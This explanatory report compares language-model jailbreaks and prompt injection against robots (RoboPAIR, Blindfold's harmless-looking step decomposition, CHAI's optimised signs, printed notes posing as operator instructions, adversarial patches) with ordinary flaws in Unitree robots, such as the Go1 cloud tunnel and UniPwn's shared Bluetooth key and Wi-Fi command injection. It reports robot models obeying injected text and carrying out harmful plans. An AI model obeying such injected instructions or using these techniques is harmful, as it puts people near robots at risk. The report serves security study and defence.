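# Ordinary security flaws and language-model jailbreaks as ways to hijack consumer robots

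## How is a language-model-controlled robot built, and what does it mean to hijack one?

Within a few years, robot dogs and humanoid robots have moved from research laboratories into homes, schools and workplaces. Unitree Robotics, of Hangzhou, China, makes two of the best known, the Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid. The Go2 connects to a phone app and to Unitree's servers. Most versions also take spoken orders, which a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) turns into movements.

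Researchers have shown two ways to take over such a robot. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) got a Go2's language model to accept requests it normally refused. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the Go2's radio links, app, cloud accounts and circuit boards, and concluded that its main risks lie outside the model. The way the robot turns an order into movement helps explain how both can be right.

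### From a spoken order to the motors

The Go2 weighs about 15 kg and stands 40 cm high. *Go2 Robot Dog* (Wei and Izairi, 2024), a guide for the distributor Weston Robot, lists three versions, the Air, Pro and Edu. All three have a camera, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and remote control by app. The Pro and Edu add a voice function and a 4G connection, and only the Edu lets buyers run their own programs. The basic Air therefore cannot be moved by spoken commands.

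Suppose the owner of a Pro says "walk backward three metres" to the robot or into the phone app. Software turns the speech into text, adds it to a system prompt (the maker's standing instructions, placed before a user's words), and sends both to a language model over the internet. Robey and colleagues concluded that the model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 because the robot's answers named it and the feature's release date fitted. They add that they cannot be certain, and Unitree may have changed the model since.

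According to Wei and Izairi, each new Go2 comes with a 120-yuan credit that pays for GPT services and remote data transfer, and once the credit runs out, the app can reach the robot only through the robot's own Wi-Fi hotspot. Running out of credit presumably cuts off the model but leaves the hotspot as a direct way into the robot.

Robey and colleagues got the Go2 to recite its system prompt in Chinese, and published a translation. The prompt describes the model as a playful pet named BenBen and lists 24 functions it may call. Eighteen are motion primitives, which are ready-made movements such as walk, sit, jump or roll over. The other six take photographs, play music, stop music, set the volume, answer questions about the camera picture, and switch obstacle avoidance on or off. The model must reply with Python code that names a function and its settings, such as the walking function with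 a distance of minus three metres. Unitree's software then extracts the code and runs it.

The translated prompt doesn't forbid any actions. One of its rules is that "executing commands correctly has absolute priority", so the refusals Robey and colleagues got when they asked outright for something harmful probably came from GPT's training. The prompt also treats every speaker as the "master" and has no rule for telling the owner from a stranger, so any check on who is talking would have to happen elsewhere in the system.

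On the Go2, Unitree's own gait controller handles balance and locomotion, according to the German distributor MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree Go2 (EDU) · Quadruped*. A call to the walking function doesn't specify when each leg moves, so the controller turns "back three metres" into a stream of movements for 12 joints, three per leg. The engineering firm Simplexity took a Go2 apart and found the same motor at all 12 joints, each with its own small control board.

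Walking on four legs requires constant correction. In the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) puts the rate at 100 to 1,000 corrections a second and warns that a 50-millisecond delay can make a robot miss its footing on stairs. A model that answers over the internet is far too slow for this, so it chooses from a list of commands and the controller moves the legs. Someone who gains influence over only the model can use only those commands, but they include walking, jumping, photographing people and turning off obstacle avoidance.

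### Ways to the motors that leave out the model

Commands can also enter the path further down, without involving a language model. The University of Southampton's *ros control* explains how a program can call the Go2's ready-made actions, such as sitting and jumping, from ROS, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. One of the calls locks every joint and can act as an emergency stop. MYBOTSHOP describes an even lower level, meant for experts, where a program drives individual joints with no built-in balancing.

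Most owners steer the robot through the phone app. A new Go2 has no network connection, so the app first contacts it over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio link. Huang and colleagues reconstructed this set-up step, called provisioning. The app and robot exchange greeting messages, then the app requests the robot's serial number and sends the owner's Wi-Fi name and password and a country code. The robot joins the network and reports the result. They then open a faster link over WebRTC, a standard for live video and data, which carries video and sensor readings to the app and movement commands to the robot.

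Other software can use the same protocol as the app. *Unitree WebRTC Connect*, a free Python package on PyPI, uses it to steer a Go2 or G1 from an ordinary computer. The package can connect through the robot's hotspot, over a shared local network, or remotely through Unitree's relay server, which requires a Unitree account login. According to its description, none of this requires a "jailbreak" in the older sense of removing a manufacturer's locks from a device.

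Such a package is a convenience for owners, not an attack, but it shows how much depends on the checks that protect the link. One of those checks is the cloud account. During set-up, Unitree's server ties the robot's serial number to an account, and whoever holds that account can connect to the robot remotely. A wireless connection can also deliver new firmware, the maker's software that is stored on the robot's computers and runs them. Wei and Izairi list over-the-air updating as a feature of all three versions of the Go2.

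The robot runs on an ordinary Linux computer. Huang and colleagues found that it accepts remote logins from other devices on the same network, and that its main board has a USB mode that lets someone with a cable read and rewrite the firmware. Such features are useful for development and repair, but an intruder who gets in through one of them can alter the programs between the menu and the motors, and the language model's refusals can't prevent this.

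Sabouri states that authentication at one layer of such a system does not automatically extend to the next. A model's refusal is limited in the same way. It applies only to requests that pass through the model, and many commands reach a Go2 by other routes.

Nine of the ten weaknesses that Huang and colleagues report lie outside the model. This supports their conclusion in terms of the number of weaknesses, but the number doesn't show which one an intruder would choose. All ten also come from a single product, although Huang and colleagues expect other makers' robots to share the underlying problems.

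### What counts as hijacking

Hijacking a robot means making it act for someone who has no right to command it, or in ways that its safeguards should prevent. A stranger who takes control of a neighbour's Go2 and walks it around the garden has hijacked it, even if the walk does no harm. An owner who tricks his own robot into ramming a visitor has also hijacked it, even though he has the right to control it.

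Unlike a hijacked smart speaker, a hijacked robot has a body that can move. Sabouri calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres a second carries about 225 joules, enough to injure someone severely. The Go2 is much lighter, at about 15 kg, and the same formula (half the mass times the speed squared) gives about 92 joules at the Pro's top speed of 3.5 metres a second. A robot dog can also carry its camera into rooms where nobody would have put one.

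A jailbreak is input that gets a language model to do something its safety training or instructions should make it refuse. Prompt injection is text or speech that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the model picks up those instructions from its surroundings, for example from a sign in front of the camera. The Go2's system prompt also lets the model search the web and continue from the results, so a web page could conceivably carry an attacker's instructions too.

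Jailbreaks and injections often occur together. A jailbreak overcomes a model's refusal, while an injection changes whose instructions the model follows. An injected order may contain nothing that a model would refuse. For example, a thief could inject "Come to the front door," an order that would be harmless if it came from the robot's owner.

An ordinary flaw is a security fault in software, radio links, accounts or hardware that does not depend on how a language model behaves. Examples include a guessable password and an app that fails to verify which server it is connecting to. The most valuable access an intruder can gain through an ordinary flaw is root access, which is unrestricted administrative control of a computer's operating system. With root access to the right computer on a robot, an intruder can replace programs, copy what the sensors record, and install software that survives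 a restart. Many flaws give an intruder less, perhaps only a Wi-Fi password or use of the app's controls.

Every attack also depends on the attacker's position, meaning what the attacker can already reach. This may be the robot's microphone, the owner's app, the area within radio range, the local network, or only the internet. An attack through the USB port requires access to the robot itself. Position is separate from the labels common in language-model research, where a white-box attacker has full access to a system's inner workings, a gray-box attacker has partial access, and a black-box attacker can only put questions to the model. For example, Robey and colleagues class their Go2 experiment as black-box, but they state that it requires physical access to the robot, which they consider a significant barrier for anyone with bad intentions.

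### How to read a CVE entry

Public advisories often list ordinary flaws under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which consists of a year and a serial number. The number identifies the flaw, so that a maker, a researcher and a customer know they are discussing the same one. It does not show how severe the flaw is or whether anyone has used it against a victim, and many real flaws never receive a CVE number.

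Many entries also have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9.0 and above is critical. The basic score combines how hard the flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do to the secrecy, integrity and availability of the affected system. The difficulty depends on where the attacker has to be (anywhere on the internet, on a neighbouring network, within radio range or at the device), how complex the attack is, whether it requires an existing account, and whether a user has to do something first.

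The score measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely it is to be exploited, so criminals may make daily use of a flaw that scores 5 and never use one that scores 9. The basic score also has no separate entry for bodily harm, so a fault in a robot that might knock over a child can score the same as a fault in an office printer.

CVE lists also cannot settle a comparison between ordinary flaws and jailbreaks, because a phrase that gets past a model's refusals rarely receives a CVE number. If a robot has a long list of CVEs and none are jailbreaks, that mostly reflects what the CVE system records.

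### The question in dispute

People disagree about whether someone who wanted to misuse a consumer robot would be more likely to exploit an ordinary security flaw or jailbreak its language model. The answer affects how useful research on jailbreaking robots is. If ordinary flaws are easier to use and give more control, that research may address an attack that nobody has reason to try. The counterargument is that makers know how to repair ordinary flaws, but nobody yet knows how to make a language model refuse reliably, so jailbreaks could still work after the ordinary flaws are fixed.

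Attacks differ in the access they require. One that works over the internet has far more potential users and victims than one that requires standing beside the robot. Attacks also differ in difficulty, since an attacker with the right access may still need skill, equipment and weeks of work, and in whether work done on one robot carries over to the next thousand. The control they give ranges from a single preset movement to lasting root access. Greater control can require closer access. The Go2's USB port, for example, exposes the whole firmware, but only to an intruder who has physical possession of the robot.

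Evidence that attacks have been used outside research is the hardest kind to find. Most of what researchers publish is a proof of concept, a working demonstration of an attack, usually on a robot they own or have borrowed. This shows that the attack is possible and roughly what it requires. Proof that someone has used it against a victim can come only from an incident documented by a maker, an owner, the police or an investigator.

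## What have jailbreak experiments on robots shown?

In October 2024, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania presented RoboPAIR, a program that writes jailbreaks for robots. They tried it on three systems, including the Go2, and it succeeded in every trial. Researchers have since attacked newer models and models that output movements directly, and have used printed signs instead of spoken requests. The experiments vary considerably in how much they use physical robots.

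### How RoboPAIR finds a jailbreak

RoboPAIR adapts PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an earlier method for jailbreaking chatbots. In PAIR, one language model, the attacker, writes a prompt meant to get forbidden text from another model, the target. A judge model scores the target's answer from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak). The attacker then revises the prompt based on the answer and the score. This repeats until the score passes a chosen threshold or the rounds run out. PAIR needs only the target's answers, so it works on models whose inner workings are secret.

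PAIR did much worse on robots, for two reasons. First, its prompts tend to request information, often in the form of a story. Such a prompt can make a chatbot write a forbidden scene about planting a bomb, but that text doesn't make a robot move. Second, when PAIR did obtain code, the code often called functions the robot didn't have, such as an invented command to detonate a bomb, or specified movements that the surroundings made impossible. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) uses the term "policy executability" for the requirement that the model produce valid commands the robot can physically carry out.

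RoboPAIR gives the attacker a list of the robot's functions and some examples of harmful actions, and it instructs the judge to consider whether an answer contains code. It also adds a fourth model, the syntax checker, which scores the answer from 1 to 10 on whether its functions exist on the robot. The loop stops early only if both scores reach their thresholds, which Robey and colleagues set at the maximum of 10. Otherwise it runs for ten rounds, and they use the best attempt. GPT-4 served as attacker, judge and syntax checker, and two human experts checked the resulting jailbreaks.

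The finished prompts are ordinary sentences that typically tell the robot to act out a role. This makes them easier to read aloud to a robot dog than the strings of gibberish used in some chatbot jailbreaks.

### The three test systems

Dolphins, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a driving model that answers questions about video clips. The researchers had full access to it. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced a plan that would be dangerous for a car to follow, and no vehicle moved during the test. The Jackal is a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics. The researchers used GPT-4o as its planner and had partial knowledge of the system. They could only make spoken requests to the Go2.

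The Jackal and the Go2 were tested on the same seven tasks: bomb detonation, blocking an emergency exit, searching for weapons, knocking warehouse shelves onto a person, entering a forbidden zone, covert surveillance and colliding with a person. Dolphins was tested on seven driving tasks, such as running a red light. Each method was tried five times on each task, for a total of 35 attempts per system. The table shows how many succeeded.

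| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Reworded request after a refusal | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed template around the request | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The models refused most direct requests. The five direct requests that succeeded on Dolphins all asked it to drive through a stop sign.

An attack that succeeded in all 35 trials could still have a true success rate as low as about 92%, at the usual 95% confidence level, if the trials were independent. But the researchers repeated seven tasks five times each, and repeats of the same task tend to have similar results. If only the seven tasks count as separate evidence, the lower limit falls to about 65%, which would still be high enough for an attacker.

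Choi reports in the IEEE Spectrum article *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that RoboPAIR took only days to reach a 100% success rate on all three systems. Robey and colleagues also found that the jailbroken Jackal sometimes went beyond their requests. When they told it to look for weapons, it also suggested ways of using desks and chairs to hit people.

### What the simple rewording implies

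The second row of the table matters more than the last. It shows what Robey and colleagues call an in-context jailbreak. They first made the harmful request outright, and the model refused. They then asked again, leaving out the details that made the request harmful. The refused request stayed in the conversation, so the model's input still included the stated purpose. In the bomb task, the second request was to walk forward one metre and sit down. The Go2 complied in 34 of 35 trials.

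A Go2 that refused ordinary orders such as walking and sitting would be useless, but whether these actions cause harm depends on what is on the robot's back and who is standing in front of it. Robey and colleagues contrast this with chatbots, where bomb-making instructions are harmful whoever reads them. They conclude that robots controlled by language models are "fundamentally unaligned", even when nobody is trying to trick them. The Go2's model apparently reacted to alarming words and had almost no way to recognise a harmful action without them.

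An order to walk and sit contains nothing to refuse, so it counts as a jailbreak only because of the earlier refusal. The result does reveal a weakness, since a person who had just heard about the bomb would probably refuse the second request too. But an attacker has no reason to mention the bomb. When ordinary movements are harmful only because of the circumstances, the attacker mainly needs to be able to give the robot orders, and a clever prompt adds little.

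This makes RoboPAIR less important than its perfect score suggests. On the Go2, it succeeded in one more trial than the reworded request. Robey and colleagues ask whether automated methods like theirs are necessary. The clearest case for them is covert surveillance on the Jackal, where PAIR and RoboPAIR both worked in all five trials, while the reworded request worked in two and the template in none.

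The researchers also dictated short pieces of code to the Go2, using its own functions and the same kind of template. This worked in all 35 trials. One piece told the robot to walk forward and switched off obstacle avoidance, so the Go2 would collide with anything in its path. Obstacle avoidance doesn't depend on the language model's judgement, so it should have been a backup when the model failed, but a spoken request could turn it off.

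### Limits of the Go2 experiment

Robey and colleagues ran the ten-round search on a computer rather than on the robot, using OpenAI's models with the system prompt they had extracted from the Go2. They then read the finished prompts into the Unitree app on an iPhone. Since they had only inferred that the Go2 used GPT-3.5, they repeated the search with GPT-4. RoboPAIR again succeeded in all 35 trials, while PAIR's successes fell from 17 to 13.

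An attacker who has the owner's phone with the app open can already steer the robot manually, and could walk it into a person without a jailbreak. A spoken jailbreak would be more useful to a visitor who can talk to the robot but has no access to the phone. The experiment did not test that situation.

The harmful tasks were also modest in practice. Robey and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the Go2 physically performed the requested action, and every action was a combination of the 24 functions on its menu. For "bomb delivery", the robot walked a metre and sat down without carrying a bomb. For covert surveillance, it stepped back, lay down, took a picture and reported any people in it. The researchers acknowledge that all three systems lacked the awareness and reasoning to do harm without targeted prompting in a suitable setting. A prompt injection has since gone much further,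 gaining root access on a humanoid.

The Go2 result shows that one commercial robot's refusals were easy to get around in 2024, but it provides little evidence about how much harm a stranger could do with the robot.

### Harmful plans made of harmless steps

Other researchers attacked robot planners at about the same time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes BadRobot, a set of voice-based attacks with 230 malicious requests. The attacks worked on three research frameworks for language-model-controlled robots, but *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* reports that they often produced no physical action. Another method, POEX, searches for text to add to a harmful request. According to *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), it tunes that text so that the resulting plan remains executable.

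Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, developed an attack called Blindfold that exploits the weakness behind the reworded request. It gives the robot a series of steps that each look innocent but together cause harm, without ever stating the harmful aim. For instance, a request to destroy someone's phone becomes a set of instructions that ends with the phone in an oven.

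The imagined attacker is in a factory, a shopping mall or another public place where anyone can speak or type to the robot. He can look around beforehand but can't practise on the robot, because people would notice. He therefore prepares the attack on his own computer with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusals he has disabled.

The small model first breaks the aim into steps. Blindfold then removes each step in turn and has the model score how harmful the remaining plan looks, from 1 to 5. The step whose removal lowers the score most is most likely to reveal the plan's harmful aim, so Blindfold surrounds it with harmless tasks involving other objects. A rule-based checker then compares each step with a map of the room. For example, a one-armed robot can pick up a cup only if it is near the cup and its gripper is empty. If a step breaks a rule, the small model revises the plan.

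Huang, Yang and colleagues tested 187 harmful instructions on eight language models in VirtualHome, a household simulator. They gave each model an extra prompt-based safety check and allowed each attack a single attempt. The Blindfold attack got past the safeguards more than 80% of the time on every model. Two other attacks, BadRobot and POEX, succeeded less than 55% of the time on the open models and less than 40% on the closed ones, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

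The researchers also measured how many of the accepted plans had the intended effect, and multiplying that rate by the acceptance rate gives the overall chance of success. On GPT-4o, plain harmful instructions were accepted 27.4% of the time and 26.4% of those worked, or about 7% overall. With Blindfold, the figures were 93.2% and 77.6%, or about 72% overall. Removing the disguise alone lowered the overall rate to about 48%, while removing the feasibility check alone lowered it to about 37%. By this measure, ensuring that the robot could carry out the plan contributed more than hiding the plan's purpose.

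The physical test used an industrial-style robot arm, the UFactory xArm 6, with GPT-4o as its planner. Of 20 harmful instructions, 18 got past the safeguards and the arm carried out 12. Its built-in limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles were on throughout. In one trial it moved to a toy standing in for a person and closed its gripper on the toy's hair. The researchers used water in place of toxic liquid, but described the stand-ins to the model as the real thing.

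The researchers also supplied the coordinates of the objects, so that poor vision wouldn't affect the test of planning. A robot that had to find the objects with its own cameras would probably have completed fewer than 12 tasks. The eight newer models all came out after GPT-3.5, but none came out in 2026, which also limits the evidence.

### Orders on a sign

All of these attackers have to talk or type to the robot. With indirect prompt injection, an attacker only needs to place text where the robot's camera will see it. Robots are vulnerable to this when their planner is a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as words and may treat text in an image as an instruction.

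In *CHAI* (Command Hijacking against Embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to mislead drones and vehicles. They assume an attacker who can't touch the robot or break into its software, but who knows its standing instructions and can query the same AI model the robot uses in advance.

A sign with a plain command on it often fails. In one example, a driving system built on GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, and obeyed the sign only when the researchers changed its colours. CHAI therefore searches for an effective combination of wording and colours. An attacker model generates short phrases, tests them and lists the ones that work. An optimiser then tries phrases and colours together on many pictures of the scene, so that the sign will also work from angles the attacker hasn't seen.

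The wording of the attack matters more than its appearance. When GPT-4o chose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, a poor phrase in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time. A good phrase in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and the full method succeeded 72.8% of the time.

The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without a sign. InternVL is a smaller model with openly available weights. None of the pictures in the first three rows had been used to design the signs.

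| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing roof (simulated pictures) | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Identifying a police car (simulated pictures) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving decision (street photographs) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
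| Small real vehicle, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL made many of these mistakes even without the sign, so its last column overstates the attack's effect. In the driving test, the sign added only about 18 percentage points. For GPT-4o, nearly the whole effect came from the sign.

The last two rows show the results of the physical test. Burbano and colleagues parked one small robotic vehicle in front of another, so that the model should have ordered a stop, and added a printed sign urging it forward. They varied the lighting and positions and took photographs with the second vehicle's camera. An attack succeeded if the model responded to a photograph with an order to proceed, so the percentages don't measure actual collisions. In one explanation, GPT-4o identified a possible collision but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

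Burbano and colleagues tested complete flights in a simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the cluttered roof in 92% of runs when a sign there declared that roof safe, even though the drone's view changed throughout the approach.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested ordinary printed notes without any optimisation. They photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan a robot arm's next move. They ran 5,670 trials across the models, using 20 misleading notes and one harmless one, three table arrangements and three phrasings of the operator's command, with ten repeats of each combination. The misleading notes worked in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B.

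Those averages combine notes with very different success rates. Simple labels, such as one marking a basket as the default place for fruit, never worked. Notes presented as coming from the operator, the control system or a safety procedure succeeded between 57% and 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. The models often accepted these claims, though they had no way to check them.

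More detailed commands did not protect the robot. When the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, the success rate of notes that replaced the rule rose from 0% to 20% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 38% on Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read the text and obeyed it. Qwen's low rate came mostly from overlooking the notes, which makes it less reassuring. Whenever its explanation mentioned a note without explicitly rejecting it, Qwen had followed the note, so a more conspicuous note might work more often.

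No arm moved in these trials, and at worst an apple would have ended up in the wrong basket. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) provides physical evidence on a smaller scale, with two cases on a JetCobot robot arm run by GPT-4o. In one, the arm picked up a toy despite a handwritten warning about wet paint. In the other, a phrase in a nearby artwork made it refuse a legitimate request. Covering up all the text in the picture stopped every attack by Samarakoon and colleagues, but it would also hide genuine warnings that a robot should follow.

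These experiments used research set-ups rather than consumer robot dogs or humanoids. A sign might conceivably influence the Go2's model too, since the model can receive input from the camera, but Robey and colleagues attacked it only through speech.

### Models that output movements directly

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and an instruction, and directly outputs the robot's movements. It has no menu of ready-made commands and usually no written plan that a safety filter could inspect. Most published attacks on VLA models use a specially designed object or printed patch in the camera's view rather than words. The pattern on the object or patch disrupts how the model turns images into movements.

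An attack usually makes the robot fail at its task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a physical robot tried each of two tasks 50 times without an adversarial patch and 50 times with one. With the patch, its success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. To design the patch, the attacker needed some access to the model's inner workings and a record of the start of the robot's movement.

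*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that placing an object in the scene had a similar effect on two VLA models, Pi0 and RDT, across 13 simulated tasks. The object reduced success rates by 31.2% to 39.9%, and success fell to about 2% in more complex scenes. In a test on a real two-armed robot, the attack had what the paper calls a sim-to-real transfer rate of 81.4% to 82.2%.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) comes closer to hijacking a robot than attacks that only sabotage its task, such as by making it drop a bottle. While a real Franka robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket, a printed patch drove the arm to a position the attackers had chosen and held it there. The arm resumed its task when they removed the patch, and the patch controlled it again when they put it back.

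The same paper reports that simulated patches succeeded 86.0% of the time against OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, when the attackers had no access to its inner workings. But it also reports a 23.5% "success" rate with no patch at all, so the measure evidently includes tasks that the robot would have failed anyway.

Researchers have also begun to attack VLA models with words. Samarakoon and colleagues cite one team that adapted chatbot jailbreaks to gain complete control over the movements of VLA-controlled robots. If this also works on commercial products, an attacker could make a robot perform movements that its maker had not preset, which the Go2 jailbreak could not do.

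## How do the disclosed Bluetooth and cloud flaws give an attacker control?

Three public disclosures describe ordinary flaws that have given attackers control of Unitree's robots. In March 2025, researchers revealed an undocumented cloud tunnel on the Go1, the robot dog that preceded the Go2. UniPwn, disclosed in September 2025, exploited the Bluetooth set-up step on four newer models. UniBLEed, disclosed in August 2026, gave root access on the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 humanoid.

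All three flaws centered on secret keys. A management key opened the tunnels to Go1 dogs. All the robots affected by UniPwn contained the same Bluetooth key. By 2026 each G1 EDU had its own key, but one of Unitree's servers would give it to people who didn't own the robot.

### The tunnel in the Go1

The Go1 robot dog contains a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that a remote-access program called CloudSail started on this computer whenever the dog powered up. AHA!, a hackers' group authorized to assign CVE numbers, published their finding as the advisory *CVE-2025-2894* (2025).

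CloudSail creates a cloud tunnel. A home or office router normally blocks connections that start outside, but a program running inside the network can help set up a connection that the router lets through. CloudSail has a legitimate main use, which is to control industrial machines and connected devices behind such routers remotely. AHA! objects that Unitree left CloudSail out of the Go1's documentation and gave owners no chance to accept or refuse it.

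Anyone using the tunnel needed a valid API key, a secret code that a program sends to an online service to prove it has permission. With the key, that person could reach the robot from anywhere on the internet, along with anything the robot could reach on the owner's network. AHA! points out that an intruder could therefore use a Go1 to enter an otherwise protected network.

An intruder who came through the tunnel still needed a user name and password to log in to the Raspberry Pi. But the Go1 used a standard pair with a password that was very easy to guess, so the login gave no real protection if the owner had left it unchanged. Changing it could cause problems, because some of the robot's own scripts relied on that exact pair. AHA!'s instructions for disabling the tunnel start with the standard login and continue as root, so an intruder could presumably have gained root access the same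 way. AHA! describes the result as complete remote control of the dog.

AHA! gives this flaw a severity score of 6.1, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, both give 6.6. The 6.1 looks like a mistake, because AHA! and OpenCVE list identical ratings for attack difficulty and damage, and the CVSS formula turns those ratings into 6.6.

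Both scores are modest for a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a robot over the internet. The damage ratings are all at their maximum, but the formula lowers the score because the attacker needs high privileges and the attack is complex. Both conditions reflect the need for a key, and without them the formula gives 9.8. The lower score therefore depends on the key staying secret, and people outside Unitree had already obtained it.

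The maker of CloudSail is also unclear. AHA! names Oray, a Chinese remote-access company, but this is doubtful because the list of running programs in the same advisory places CloudSail in a folder called "zhexi", which suggests a different company or brand. OpenCVE and INCIBE name no maker.

According to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree received a first warning about a suspected backdoor on 2 December 2023, via Twitter. The researchers published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed Unitree the next day. On 23 March, almost sixteen months after the first warning, Unitree cancelled the known key without announcing it.

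Cancelling the key cut off everyone who had it, and owners didn't have to do anything. But the CloudSail program remained on the dogs, so a new key would open the tunnels again. AHA! therefore advises owners to disable the program themselves, which means logging in to the Raspberry Pi and typing commands.

#### A backdoor or a careless default

Soon after the disclosure, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, called the flaw an intentional breach of national security, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for a third party's tunnel service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. It added that its Go2 and humanoid robots used a more secure version and did not have this vulnerability.

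In its reply, Unitree disputes who was to blame but largely confirms what someone with the key could do. If hackers with the key could alter programs on a customer's robot, Unitree could have done so too. Unitree also treats the theft of the key as the problem, but AHA!'s complaint about the missing documentation would apply even if nobody had stolen the key.

People also use "backdoor" in two senses. AHA! classes the tunnel as hidden functionality, which means only that the product has a feature its users don't know about. Moolenaar's accusation is about the tunnel's purpose. The technical findings don't establish that purpose, because a company might install the same program to spy, or install it for remote repairs and forget to remove it. The weak standard password is easier to explain as carelessness, since it would also help intruders with no connection to the company.

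Six months later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Makris returned to the question of whether Unitree was introducing such vulnerabilities on purpose or through sloppy development, and answered that both would be "equally bad". He is right for an owner worried about outsiders, because a stranger with the key can do the same things in either case. Intent matters more to an owner deciding whether to trust the company's next update.

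### UniPwn and the shared Bluetooth key

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, which they had discovered with Konstantin Severov. It affected the newer Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the newer G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum said that, to its knowledge, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

UniPwn starts with the Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) setup process. During setup, a robot has to accept messages from a phone it has never connected to, so it needs a way to tell its owner's phone from a stranger's. Unitree's robots relied on two weak checks.

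The affected robots accepted only encrypted messages, but they all contained the same encryption key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could send valid messages to the rest. Makris posted the key on X in July 2025, and Huang and colleagues found the same key in their audit of the Go2.

The robot then checked that the sender had permission by requiring a fixed word encrypted with the shared key. The word was the same for every owner and every robot, so this check didn't stop an attacker who already had the key. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the main advisory on UniPwn, concludes that there was effectively no authentication beyond the key.

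An attacker who passed both checks could take control of the robot's computer through the Wi-Fi set-up form. The robot inserted the network name and password into a line of text and sent that line to its command interpreter, the program that carries out typed instructions. Certain characters mark the end of a piece of text and the start of a new command. Unitree's software did not neutralise those characters, so an attacker could put a command where the network name or password should go. That command ran as root because the script that restarted the Wi-Fi ran as root.

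Security specialists call this fault command injection. It resembles prompt injection, since in both cases a computer treats a stranger's text as an instruction. But programmers can reliably prevent command injection by passing the name and password as data that the interpreter never reads as commands.

The proof of concept only restarted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could go much further by hiding a program in the start-up routine to copy data off the robot and block new firmware without the owner knowing. Such a program might prevent the manufacturer's eventual fix from ever being installed.

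UniPwn has four CVE entries. The scores below come from BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*.

| Entry | Fault | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-60250 | Same encryption key in every affected robot | 5.0 |
| CVE-2025-60251 | Fixed word accepted as proof of permission | 4.7 |
| CVE-2025-35027 | Wi-Fi details run as commands when the robot joins a network | 7.3 |
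| CVE-2025-60017 | Wi-Fi details run as commands when the robot restarts its own hotspot | 8.2 |

The two weak checks have low scores because each entry describes a single fault. A shared key does no damage by itself, but it lets an attacker reach the Wi-Fi form. Ranking the list by score would put the two faults that let the attacker in at the bottom.

The 7.3 score is probably too low as well. It is based on a rating that an attacker needs some existing privileges on the robot, which AHA! itself calls somewhat misleading because the login is so easy to bypass. It is also based on a rating of no effect on availability, although the published demonstration restarts the robot. The CVSS formula gives 8.8 when both ratings are corrected.

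AHA! reported that the flaw affected every Go2, G1, H1 and B2 with current firmware, and listed tested versions up to 1.1.8 for the Go2 and 1.4.4 for the G1. According to *CVE-2025-35027*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the flaw reached all these products because the dogs and humanoids share firmware. It would therefore affect even the basic Go2 Air, which has no voice function to jailbreak.

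### How a robot-to-robot worm would spread

UniPwn is wormable because an infected robot has everything it needs to infect another. It has a Bluetooth radio, and root access lets the attacker's program use it. Nearby robots accept the same key and the same fixed word, and nobody has to press a button first.

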